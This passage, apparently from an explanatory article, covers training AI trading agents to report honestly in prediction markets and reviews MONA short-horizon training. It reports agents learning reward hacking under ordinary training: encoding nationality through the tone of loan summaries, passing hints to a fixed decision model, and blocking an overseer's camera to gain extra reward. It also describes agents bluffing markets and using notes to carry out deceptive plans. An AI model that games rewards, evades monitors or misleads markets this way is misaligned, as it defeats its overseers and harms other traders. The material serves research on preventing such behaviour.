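In another task, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the summaries. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. The MONA model did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

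The third task, which has the clearest figures, requires an agent in a small grid world to push one box into a hole, but the agent can block a camera and be rewarded for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, it never cheated and did the job properly 99.9 per cent of the time, but that result relied on a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with classifiers trained on data, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9 per cent of the time.

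This drop may be weak evidence about the method itself, because it comes from a small pilot in which the best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat.

An agent that always trades honestly and immediately may lose profit, depending on the signals. In the coin market, it earns 38 per cent less on average than one that waits for Bob. When the signals are conditionally independent, it loses nothing. Customers who bring their own agents to an exchange have no reason to accept a loss like the one in the coin market, so the method mainly suits operators who train the traders themselves.

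The reward for a trade must also not depend on how others respond to it. An LMSR payment meets this requirement because it depends only on the event's outcome and the prices just before and after the trade. The market value of the agent's account does not, since it rises when other traders follow a bluff. In a self-resolving market, even the payment depends on later forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues found that an agent can learn to exploit this kind of dependence. When they based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a fixed model made from the agent's summaries, the agent learned to pass hints about nationality to that model. A developer could make a similar mistake by training many agents on single trades and then keeping those with the highest total profit.

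### Memory, notes and shared profits

Rewarding each trade separately removes one reason to plan ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be myopic. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still pursue a scheme that its training never rewarded. A language model can describe a bluff before anyone trains it to trade, and prompting it to maximize total profit may be enough to make it try one.

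If a language-model agent can leave notes for its own later turns, they help it carry out a bluff, in which it first pushes the price the wrong way and later profits by correcting it. If the developer credits a note with the profit from later trades, training again rewards the whole plan. If the developer gives notes no credit, the agent has no incentive to keep useful records either, unless an overseer rewards them. Deleting the notes is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because only the first move of a bluff requires foresight. On a later turn, an agent that sees the wrong price will correct it for profit, just as an honest trader would.

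Pooling rewards across accounts can create an incentive to mislead. Suppose a developer trains Alice's two accounts on their combined profit. The second account's expected gain of 230 dollars exceeds the first account's loss of 40.5 dollars, so training reinforces the bluff even though each account trades only once. To prevent this, the developer has to reward each account only for its own trade.

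### Choosing a remedy

The table compares the remedies. Its last column covers only the experiments described in the papers that propose or test each one.

| Remedy | What the operator has to know or control | Main cost | Tests with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade each | Who owns each account | Late information stays out of the price | Honest reports in one simulated decision market, with no linked accounts |
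| Ghoneim and Williamson's payments | Who owns each account, and that private estimates are honest | A possible loss that grows with every trader | None |
| Falling stakes | Roughly how traders' errors are correlated | Little reward for late corrections | None |
| Self-resolving market | That signals are conditionally independent and each owner trades once | Flat fees, and no outcome to correct shared errors | None |
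| Short-horizon training | How the agents are trained and rewarded | Profit from waiting, and possibly competence | Coding, loan and grid-world tasks, but no trading |

The first row shows the version of Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated decision market that uses a lottery and scaled payments. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step for their design is to test it empirically.

An open exchange usually can't tell which accounts have the same owner, so falling stakes suit it better. A company that runs all the traders in an internal market can do better by giving each agent one turn in a fixed order and training it only on the payment for that turn. Copies of one model may still make the same mistakes, but the payments would give none of them a reason to lie, because the proof that honesty is the best strategy for an agent that trades only once holds however the agents' signals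 are related.
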